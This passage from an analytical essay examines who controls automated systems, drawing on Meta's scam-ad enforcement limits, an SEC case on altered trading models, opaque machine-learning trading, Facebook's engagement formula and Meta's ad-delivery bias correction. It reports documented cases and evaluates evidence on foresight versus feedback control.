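The penalty's effect depends on how much the scammer makes from each victim. Suppose a scam ad bids $8 for a response with a 3% chance of getting one, which makes it worth 24 cents in the simple auction described earlier, and the best honest ad is worth 16 cents. If Meta penalizes the scam ad by halving its value to 12 cents, it loses. To win again, the scammer must bid more than $10.67. A scammer who makes $9 from each victim gives up, but one who makes $200 pays. According to the documents, Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from the ones it did sell. Stone said that tests showed a fall in scam reports and a slight fall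 in revenue.

The people who wrote Meta's rules also decided what happened in other cases, whatever score the model gave. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the letter of the company's policies. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500.

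The claim that control passed from many decision-makers to a few is weaker here than in the machine shop. No clerks ever examined billions of ads a day. Automation created most of these decisions, so it is hard to name anyone who lost the authority that Meta's managers now have.

### The limit on lost revenue

The November story does not identify who chose 95%, but it reports a revenue limit that could have determined the choice. According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge told the team to be cautious and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

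A limit like this can determine a threshold without specifying one. Suppose each of the five advertisers above spends $1 million in six months, and the team is allowed to lose at most $2 million of that spending. The team can ban only the advertisers that scored 0.97 and 0.93, so it cannot use a threshold of 0.80. An engineer may still have the formal authority to set the threshold, but whoever set the limit has already largely determined it.

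The $135 million limit was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam ads it thought carried the most legal risk. The limit was looser than this comparison suggests, because another advertiser usually buys a blocked ad's slot and replaces some of the lost revenue. However, the limit also counted revenue from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake, which made it somewhat tighter.

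Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's plans support his account, since it aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a far larger drop than a 0.15% limit would seem to allow. But Meta could have had both the limit and the plan if it expected other ads to replace most of the lost revenue. The manager's message suggests that the number was binding, at least for the team.

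Top executives set the targets. In October 2024 they showed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, a plan for a "moderate" approach that would concentrate on countries where regulators seemed likely to act soon. After that meeting they settled on 7.3%, then 6% at the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

### The China team

Meta earned over $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and its staff calculated that about 19% of it came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a late 2024 document, the team was "asked to pause" because of a strategy "pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and let new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms again. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

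Stone, however, said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded, and that Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. He also said that the teams had doubled their reduction goal and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* casts doubt on how much falling reports prove, citing a 2023 estimate by Meta staff that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

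Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg said, and the documents are a leaked selection. That uncertainty matters less for the question of who has control, because in both accounts one person's instruction redirected the company's work on fraud worldwide. The accounts differ on what he wanted. If Stone is right, the rise from 9% to 16% was an unwelcome result of a well-meant order and shows that authority over a team does not guarantee control of scams. If the documents mean what they appear to mean, executives accepted the rise. A February 2025 document supports that reading. In it, managers gave up on bringing Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone later said they did this to focus on the most serious harms.

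Meta could have done more to stop scam ads by verifying the identity of every advertiser. The December stories that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint describe a plan to do this. Staff thought that Meta could introduce it in any country in under six weeks, at a cost of about $2 billion and a possible loss of up to 4.8% of revenue, nearly $8 billion on 2024 figures. Meta decided to verify everyone only where the law required it. Taiwan required it and set a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company complied in time. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads then fell by 96%, though it had also begun scanning Meta's ads itself and had set up a portal for reports.

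By the test in the previous section, Meta had a remedy and mostly chose not to use it. Stone disputes that, saying verification is no "silver bullet", and in Meta's own tests it immediately cut scam ads by at most 29%. The Taiwanese example also shows a limit on executives' authority, because a government representing 23 million people changed the rule that Meta's leaders had preferred, although some of the blocked ads ran in other countries instead.

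### A researcher and fourteen models

In trading, control may pass to a single employee. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged Jian Wu, a former model developer at the hedge fund manager Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly altered at least fourteen forecasting models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models while telling the firm that their forecasts were original.

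Copying can cost money even when every copied forecast is good. Suppose a firm puts $10 million behind each independent forecast that a share will rise. Two models that independently reach the same view justify a $20 million bet. If the second model only copies the first, the firm has doubled its bet on one opinion without knowing it. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma bought and sold in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. The firm repaid them. Berg (2025), in *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Rigged Models For $23M Profit, Feds Say*, reports that Wu allegedly made $23 million.

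These allegations are unproven. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* notes that Wu is presumed innocent of the criminal charges and remains at large. If the allegations are true, Wu had real authority without formal authority. He had no right to change the models as he did, but his changes shaped what the firm bought for 21 months. His superiors could have stopped him at any time if they had known.

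The SEC also brought a case against Two Sigma, which had left known weaknesses in its models unaddressed for four years, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*. Its two advisory companies agreed to pay $45 million each without admitting or denying the charges. Two Sigma said that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and had since improved its oversight. If the SEC is right about both cases, the managers had a remedy against the specialist but were slow to use it.

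Wu's alleged control was also narrower than the damage suggests. He could make one model copy another and expect to be paid for it. The losses were a side effect of his pursuit of a bonus, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that he was trying to lose clients' money.

American regulators had seen earlier that authority over trades was moving to the people who write the software. FINRA (2016), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, proposed that anyone who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or who supervises that work from day to day, must register as a securities trader. The SEC approved the change in April 2016 (The Hedge Fund Journal, *New FINRA Registration Requirement for Algo Traders*), and the requirement is still in the current rule (InnReg, *FINRA Rule 1220 Explained*). FINRA wanted each firm to register at least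 one person who understood and answered for both the strategy and its technical implementation (Mondaq, *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*). The rule binds only FINRA's member firms, so a researcher who works solely for a fund adviser need not register.

Trading firms can be tiny for the amount they trade. XTX Markets trades $250 billion a day with 300 employees, so at most 300 people inside the firm could be making its choices, and the researchers who design its models must be fewer.

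### Thousands of engineers

One objection is that many people run large platforms. Lees and Martin Montull describe how thousands of engineers run thousands of experiments at once on Meta's advertising system. Each engineer has a little influence, for example by improving the ranking of shoe ads by half a percent.

Even 10,000 engineers would still be few compared with the 3.4 billion people who use Meta's main products, or one for every 340,000 users. But 10,000 people are too many to act as a single group, and if authority were spread evenly among them, the phrase "control by a few" would be misleading.

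Control is spread unevenly because engineers mostly choose which changes to try, while other people choose how to judge them. Lees and Martin Montull's team monitors experiments using breakdowns of the company's overall business measures. An engineer whose change reduces both scams and revenue has to persuade someone to accept the trade-off. In early 2025, the vetting team apparently had a limit on how much revenue it could give up. An employee at Meta began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Colleagues praised the report, but when Reuters checked five accounts from one issue more than six months later, two were still running, and Meta removed them only after the reporters asked about them.

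Engineers still have considerable authority over details. No executive can read thousands of experiments, so the exact design of a ranking model reflects many small decisions that executives never saw. These decisions can add up to something important that no executive or single engineer chose, such as a feed that slowly becomes angrier. A few executives can therefore control the goal while authority over how the system reaches it is spread among many engineers.

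The other common reply is that engineers only do what executives and owners tell them. This is often true, as when X's engineers reportedly raised the reach of Elon Musk's posts, but it doesn't refute the argument, because control still belongs to a few people. Engineers can resist, though usually by leaving or talking to the press. Their bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, and it will shrink if AI agents take over more of the engineering, as Meta intends them to.

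Who gets control seems to depend on how much a person needs to know to make the important choice. A ban threshold or a revenue limit can be explained in one sentence, so an executive can set it without knowing how the model works. That is why the Meta documents point to senior managers and, on the largest questions, to Zuckerberg. In Noble's factories, the important choice was who could edit the tape. Managers gave that authority to programmers, and operators later took some of it back. Noticing a change buried in fourteen forecasting models takes a specialist, and in that case the evidence points to one researcher having control for as long as nobody checked his work.

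## The argument that designers cannot predict their own systems

Wu's managers could in principle have found what he allegedly did, because a person had made each change to the models and another person could have read it. Where a model learns its own trading strategy, there may be nothing comparable to read. The case that automation takes control from everybody, designers included, starts from this difference:

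1. Nobody writes a learned system's decision rule.
2. Its designers often cannot explain its outputs or foresee them.
3. Whoever cannot foresee what a system will do cannot steer it.
4. Control has therefore left the designers too.

If this is right, the executives and engineers who took over from traders and moderators have formal authority over their systems but much less real authority than they seem to. Because the argument is only that designers *often* cannot predict what their systems will do, it can show at most that they have often lost control.

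### Who writes the rule

Since the mid-2010s, more and more trading firms have supplemented or replaced written strategies with learned ones, whose rules nobody writes, according to ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*. But when Min and Borch (2022) described the industry in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still carried out instructions that people had defined.

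Designers can also fail to predict systems built from written rules. On 1 August 2012, dormant code at the American firm Knight Capital was unexpectedly activated and sent out millions of mistaken orders, losing the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The people who wrote the code did not foresee the loss, but they could find its cause afterwards. The designers of a learned system may be unable to predict a failure or to explain it even after it happens.

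### What foresight would require

A designer can find out what a finished model will do with a particular set of inputs by running it, but it is harder to know what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model takes 20 inputs, such as recent prices and trading volumes, and each can be at one of ten levels. There are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need over 3,000 years to try them all.

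A designer who writes the rule "never hold more than $1 million of any share" knows what it will do in all of those cases without running any. Foresight here means having a short, true statement of how a system behaves, including in untested cases. A firm can add the same limit to a learned model and get the same guarantee about the size of each holding, but not about which shares the model will buy. ScienceNordic's article adds that it is hard to choose the right limits for a system whose decisions nobody can explain.

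### What trading firms could not explain

Much of the evidence about learned trading systems comes from one research group around the sociologist Christian Borch. Between 2017 and 2020 they interviewed people at hedge funds, banks, brokers, exchanges and regulators, mostly for about an hour each, and spent time inside some of the firms. Their papers draw on 182, 189 or 213 interviews, but these probably overlap and come from one project, so agreement among the papers isn't independent confirmation. Borch's book, published in March 2026, is based on more than 200 interviews and over a decade of fieldwork, and describes the systems as opaque "even to their designers". Trading firms guard their code, so the researchers mostly relied on what people told them about it.

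Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, focused on 45 interviewees who used machine learning themselves. They found that a model replaces one kind of uncertainty with another. A trader gets a forecast of whether a share will rise, but may be unable to explain how and why the model reached it, an inability that Hansen and Borch call "critical model uncertainty".

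A quant at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done well in backtests, or trial runs, on ten years of past prices. It was the best the team had ever built, but senior management refused to trade on it, saying, "You cannot explain where the predictions are coming from."

The managers had reason to distrust the ten good years. Suppose a team tries 1,000 worthless strategies, each with an even chance of making money in any given year. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten profitable years in a row, and there is a 62% chance that at least one will manage it. A team that kept only that one would have an excellent record from a worthless strategy. Modellers call this overfitting, which means that a model fits accidents in its data as if they were patterns. Twelve of the 45 interviewees raised it as a danger. The usual check is to test the model on data that was not used to fit it,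 but this works less well each time the team tests another version on the same data. An explanation would help, because a forecast with a sensible basis is less likely to be an accident.

Other interviewees had similar trouble. A quant at an American hedge fund said that nobody can keep track of a neural network with ten or more layers of connected units. He expected simple linear models to survive because people find them intuitive. A developer who had worked at a Chicago trading firm said that new hires seldom managed to recreate machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere, and he compared the results to a coin toss.

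These accounts are good evidence that designers often cannot explain their models, but much weaker evidence that control has gone to the models. In the hedge fund's case, the managers kept the model out of the market because nobody could explain it. The asset managers Man Group and BlackRock also shelved models they found too opaque, and most traders and portfolio managers in the study were uncomfortable with models they could not follow. The argument applies mainly to the smaller number of firms that trade on complex learned systems anyway.

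### A firm that trades on them anyway

Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff, has used only machine learning to generate its trading strategies since 2014. It trades mainly futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Min and Borch interviewed 18 of its people, some several times, visited the firm three times over a year and a half, and read 324 pages of confidential documents, including incident reports. The firm let them name it, which is rare in this business. They acknowledge that the firm had an interest in looking reliable, and say they checked what staff told them against the documents and other staff's accounts.

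In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that connected Tyler Capital to America. The firm's trading system was unaffected, because it ran on a server in the exchange's data centre near Chicago, but staff in London could now monitor it only through a slower tool supplied by the exchange. The head of trading decided that this wasn't good enough and used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. Trading firms routinely do this when they are losing too much money, but Tyler Capital knew of nothing wrong with its trades.

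The decision suggests that the firm, without a rule it could read, relied on its staff to watch the system and stop it when they could not watch it properly. Stopping it took them almost 30 minutes, two-thirds of the time in which Knight Capital was ruined, though Min and Borch think staff would have acted much faster if the trades had been going wrong.

In 2018 the firm also paid an American law firm to run a simulated catastrophe, followed by a mock lawsuit. Staff had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the disaster happen, and the lawyers judged the protections very strong. The exercise showed how well the controls would contain a disaster that people had thought of in advance, so it was better evidence about the controls than about the model.

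Opacity matters less where somebody can easily check each output. Hansen and Borch also studied a European bank that settles trades for other firms and lends them money to trade with. Its risk team built a neural network to pick out unusual behaviour among millions of daily transactions. If a client that normally makes one trade a second suddenly makes 10,000, the head of the team wants to call and ask whether something has broken. The team can do this without knowing why the network flagged the client.

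### What explanation tools can tell

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the financial firms already using AI had some method meant to show why a model gave a particular output, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise by 5 cents. It would have forecast 1 cent without the data on trading volume and news, 3 cents with volume alone, and 2 cents with news alone. Adding volume first raises the forecast by 2 cents, and adding it after the news raises it by 3, so volume is credited with the average, 2.5 cents. News is credited with 1.5 cents by the same method. The two credits sum to the 4 cents by which the inputs raised the forecast.

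An engineer now knows how much volume mattered to this forecast, but not whether a further rise in volume would push the forecast up or down, or whether volume actually affects the price. Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026), in *The end of theory?*, interviewed 22 finance professionals and found this gap in practice. Several said their firms had dealt with the problem of explanation, but one described credit models that give "length of employment" as a reason for turning down a loan, which leaves applicants to guess whether they have been in the job too long or not long enough. Academic researchers have methods for identifying causes, but financial firms hardly use them.

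A list of factors is enough for some purposes, such as checking that a lender's model ignores an applicant's religion, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do when conditions change. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees worried about this. A valuation model learns from past data, which will not show that the executive behind a company's success is about to leave. Models can also drift, becoming less accurate as the world changes from the one their data described, and one interviewee said that this can happen too fast for anyone to step in. Borch (2022), in *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading*, likewise found that dramatic market changes were a particular danger for learned strategies.

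Some people who work with these systems say they get to know them by experience. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, followed one trading firm's attempt to explain its neural network's predictions, and compared the relationship between people and the network to companionship between species. A shepherd also learns what a dog is likely to do without being able to say how it decides. This knowledge is real, but it comes from situations in which the shepherd has already seen the dog.

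It is uncertain how much of this is happening now. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech published by the Bank of England in 2024, Hall said the risk lay in trading agents that firms might build in future, and that no such agents were visible in the market at the time. He thought firms were being "rightly cautious", which is consistent with what the hedge fund managers did.

### Partial understanding at UK firms

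In the Bank's 2024 survey, about 46% of firms that used AI or planned to within three years said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies in their operations, while 34% said their understanding was "complete".

Svetlova and Arnoldi present these numbers alongside a warning about how complex and opaque AI decision-making is. The Bank itself, however, attributes the result largely to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less well than the ones they had built. A bank may not know how a supplier's fraud detector works even if the supplier does. The figure therefore supports the claim that users of AI often don't understand it, but only weakly supports the claim that designers cannot predict their own systems.

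The question also covered every kind of AI in the firm, including customer service and office software. The most common type of model, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and isn't a neural network. The firms were assessing themselves, so a firm that answered "complete" may not have looked very hard.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

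Designers can also misjudge a system whose formula they wrote. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which he said was worse for people's well-being. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz report that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually leave.

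Facebook scored the interactions that a post set off and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The formula also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a holiday photo with 300 likes and 10 long comments earned 600 points, while a post that started a quarrel and got 100 likes and 50 long comments earned 1,600. An insult earned as many points as a message of condolence if both counted as significant.

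Later that year Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, so he had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers were finding the same thing. They reported that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

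Some of this was foreseeable. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised a Washington Post report on the same leaked documents, an employee had asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. But a former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

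The system's opacity explains little of this failure. People had chosen every number in the table, and any engineer could have explained why the quarrel ranked above the photo. The company failed to predict, or to take seriously, how publishers and political parties would respond to the numbers. The feed also relied on learned predictions of what users would do, but even someone who understood perfectly how those worked could not have used that knowledge to predict what a Polish party would post the following year.

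### Could not, or would not

The test of control discussed earlier is whether people had a working remedy once they knew about a problem, and whether they used it. For Facebook, the answer is different for each problem.

| Problem | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users posted less and less about their own lives, for years before 2018 | No intervention seemed to stop it | Could not steer |
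| Some harmful posts stayed at the top of feeds | Facebook halved their scores, which was not enough | Could not steer with that remedy |
| False posts about civic matters and health spread through long chains of reshares | Facebook reduced the boost for such posts in spring 2020, after tests had shown that this helped | Control, after a delay |
| The same boost applied to other subjects | Zuckerberg did not want to remove it if engagement fell | Chose not to steer |
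| The angry emoji promoted abusive posts | Facebook eventually set its weight to zero, and users saw less misinformation and violence | Control, after a delay |

The second row is the best example of engineers losing control of a system. Some posts had scores as high as a billion. Halving that leaves 500 million, which is still higher than nearly every other score. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. But the cause was simple arithmetic that someone looking at the scores could find.

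The fourth row identifies a person. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, took several proposals to Zuckerberg in April 2020. She told colleagues that he was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it materially reduced engagement. Her team could build the remedy but needed his approval to release it. His refusal counts as a choice only if the remedy would have worked on other subjects as it had on health and civic posts. That is likely, but Facebook did not confirm it by trying the remedy everywhere. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

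The last row is hard to classify as either inability or unwillingness. Managers had hesitated over such fixes because they expected to lose activity, but activity did not change when Facebook set the angry emoji's weight to zero. Their unwillingness came partly from a wrong prediction. Online experiments can substitute for foresight, and one could have corrected the managers earlier.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to a claim about society as a whole, but it does not address the researchers' narrower finding that the change rewarded anger on Facebook.

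### Twitter measures an effect it cannot explain

Twitter came closer than Facebook to the situation the argument describes. When it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users, nearly two million active accounts a day, on a feed that showed the newest posts first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, used that group to measure how much the ranked feed increased the reach of politicians' posts.

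A score of 0% meant that a post had the same reach as it would in the unranked feed, and 100% meant twice that reach. In Britain, Conservative politicians' posts scored 176% and Labour's 112%. In Canada, the Conservatives scored 167% and the Liberals 43%. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in all seven countries except Germany. The researchers did not find that the feed favoured the political extremes over the centre.

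Twitter's researchers could not say why its ranking model tended to amplify right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. The model may have favoured something about how right-wing politicians wrote. Their followers may also have replied and shared more, in which case the model was reflecting a difference in how users behaved. Twitter said at the time that finding the cause was much harder than measuring the effect, because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform.

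Using its own data and a randomised experiment, Twitter could measure a large political effect of its learned ranking model but could not explain it. This is strong evidence that designers may be unable to explain their systems, but weaker evidence that they don't know what their systems do, since Twitter now knew the size and direction of the effect and could try to change it. X, as Twitter is now called, has since replaced that model. Effects that arise between different firms' systems, as when trading algorithms triggered one another in the Flash Crash of 2010, are even harder to foresee because no firm can see all the parts.

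### People use many things they cannot explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Banks also employ traders whose thinking they cannot inspect. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down the British bank Barings with unauthorised bets that his employers failed to notice. A risk manager at the hedge fund Man AHL says in *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* that supervising machine-learning algorithms is much like supervising human portfolio managers, and that one has to get to know them.

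This objection is right that control doesn't need a full explanation, but it depends on a track record, which is a weaker guide in markets than in medicine. Aspirin's good record is useful because next year's patients will have much the same bodies as this year's. Markets change quickly, partly because other traders are looking for the same patterns. A senior director at a British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that this made trading unlike facial recognition or self-driving cars. The comparison with human traders is also limited. A bank can ask a trader what he was thinking, threaten to dismiss him or tie his bonus to the bank's long-term profit, but ScienceNordic's article points out that contracts and incentives do not work on an algorithm.

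### Deploying an opaque system is a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that software is never wholly beyond understanding. People can understand a system through its purpose, design, inputs and results, even when they cannot follow each step from input to result. Whoever deploys a system has also judged it good enough for the job. Kroll thinks that describing systems as mysterious black boxes diverts attention from the people with power over them, and that firms should have to record their assumptions and their reasons for judging a system adequate.

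The trading evidence supports his point about choice. The hedge fund's managers turned down an opaque model, although it was the best that the quant's team had made, while Tyler Capital adopted such models knowing that it could not read their strategies. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes that simpler machine-learning models need not be opaque, although people have generally thought them less powerful. If they are, a firm that insists on them may lose money to competitors that don't.

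Kroll's objection shows who is responsible better than it shows who has control. To refute the argument about lost control, Kroll must show that designers can act usefully after launch on what they learn from inputs and results.

Hansen and Borch suspect that machines are gaining the power that the designers lack. They draw on the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who argued that when a clerk condenses thousands of questionnaires into one table, the manager who reads it has to trust the clerk, which gives the clerk influence over the decision. A model that condenses millions of transactions into one forecast gains influence in the same way. Hansen and Borch allow that better explanation methods could reverse this shift. Their interviews also include managers who would not accept a model's forecasts.

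The evidence supports the first two steps for complex learned systems, though designers can often measure what they cannot explain. The evidence for the third is much weaker. The hedge fund's managers acted as though nobody could safely steer a model without understanding it. Tyler Capital, however, has traded since 2014 on strategies that no person wrote, by limiting the system, watching it and stopping it when in doubt. Which was right depends on whether designers can reliably get the results they want by correcting a system after seeing what it does.

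## Steering by testing, correcting and shutting down

People can sometimes steer a system whose behavior they cannot predict. A guest using an unfamiliar shower turns the tap, feels the water and turns the tap back if it is too hot. She usually gets the temperature she wants, even though she does not know how the boiler works and could not have predicted what a quarter-turn would do.

Steering by foresight means working out what an action will do before taking it. Steering by feedback means taking the action, measuring the result, and keeping the change or reversing it. Feedback works for the guest because she can feel the water soon after she turns the tap and can undo a mistake. If the pipe is so long that the temperature takes a minute to change, she will keep turning the tap and scald herself.

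### Control without an explanation

Suppose engineers retrain an ad-ranking model and cannot say what the new version has learned. They give it to a million randomly chosen users and leave another million on the old one. In a week, 50,000 people in the old group buy something, against 51,000 in the new group. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in which model they get, and if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about one test in 800. So the engineers keep the new model. If purchases had fallen to 49,000, they would have gone back to the old one. By repeating this with every version, they can increase purchases for years without learning why one model beats another.

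They do rely on the prediction that next month's users will behave like the users in the test. That prediction is more likely to hold for shoe ads than for fast-changing financial markets.

### Most tested ideas fail

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected estimates of how often a tested idea really improves the measure a company cares about, and calculated how many apparent successes are due to luck.

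| Company | Ideas that work | Apparent successes that are luck |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Of 1,000 ideas at Airbnb search, 80 work, and tests with the usual settings detect 64 of them. About 23 of the 920 useless ideas look like improvements by chance, so 23 of the 87 apparent successes, or 26%, are false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* found a similar rate in 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. The true effect was zero in about 70% of cases, and 18% to 25% of the results that passed the usual 5% significance test were false.

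Kohavi and colleagues warn that companies count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates. Some of the figures are also more than ten years old. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives a newer success rate of about 12% for the parts of the company that run most of its experiments. This rate understates how well the staff judge ideas, because many of the changes were maintenance that nobody expected users to prefer. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, adds that Spotify withdraws 42% of the changes it tests because other measures, such as crashes, get worse. Spotify sells its testing software, so it has a reason to make testing look indispensable, but its success rate is within the range of the others.

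These results show that the teams were poor at predicting which ideas would work, since they thought every idea worth building and most did nothing or did harm. But the same companies got what they wanted. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 experiments on search at Airbnb over a year and a half raised the rate at which visitors book by 6% in total. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, so about 20 successes, or 8% of the experiments, would account for the whole gain. A team that had trusted its own judgement would have released the other 230 changes as well. By the definition of control used here, reliably achieving a goal that one has set, Airbnb's staff controlled the booking rate, although they were wrong about their own ideas more than nine times in ten.

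### When the measurement is wrong

Feedback is only as good as the measurement. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the measure, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. To detect a rise in buyers from 5% to 5.05%, a company needs about three million users in each group. Improvements are typically this small, so steering by experiment is mostly open to companies with a great many users.

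A test with too few users can mislead badly. One published experiment, based on 919 visits, found that rounding the corners of web buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three websites with about two to three million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which they could confidently distinguish from zero. They also describe a test of rounded corners on the Wikimedia Foundation's donation box that seemed to cut donations by 15%. The staff found this implausible, and an outside statistician traced it to a fault in the way the software assigned or recorded users. The staff had no theory of how corners affect donations, but they knew roughly how large such effects usually are. Some ability to predict results is therefore necessary to notice when a test is faulty.

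At Spotify, only about 64% of experiments give a result that staff can use. The rest are faulty, stop early or include too few users. These failures leave a gap in control, though a company can close it by rerunning the test.

### Skewed ads that nobody ordered

Feedback also gave Meta a way to correct a learned system that the US government said was breaking the law. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook showed some ads disproportionately to one sex or race even when the advertiser targeted a balanced audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the method of running paired ads to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's.

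The auction can produce this skew without anyone intending it. Suppose a landlord bids $2 for a click, and Meta's model predicts that 1.2% of women and 1% of men will click. Ignoring the term for ad quality, the ad is worth 2.4 cents when shown to a woman and 2 cents when shown to a man. If the best rival ad is worth 2.2 cents for everybody, the landlord's ad wins every auction to reach women and loses every auction to reach men, so a small difference in predicted clicks means that only women see the ad.

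Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. It works like this:

1. The system estimates the mix of people who could have seen the ad, weighted by how many ads each of them saw in the past 30 days.
2. Once the ad is running, it measures the mix of people who actually see it.
3. It calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two mixes. If the possible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 60% women, the variance is ½(10% + 10%) = 10%. This is the share of showings that would have to move from women to men.
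4. A learned module raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shrink the variance, and the system measures again.

In the landlord's case, raising the bid by a fifth for some viewers would lift the ad's value from 2 cents to 2.4 and win those auctions. The module receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's sex or race, and it has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce that variance. Meta estimates race for the measurement from surnames and postal areas. People set the target, and the module corrects the ranking model, which is also a learned system. The variance can fall without anyone explaining why the ranking model skewed the ad or why the module raised a particular bid.

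### How well the correction works

The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these figures for housing ads shown more than 1,000 times:

| Measure | Ads that had to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
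| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also beat every target for ads with at least 300 showings, but nearly a third of the larger ads had a racial variance above 5%. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match mostly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

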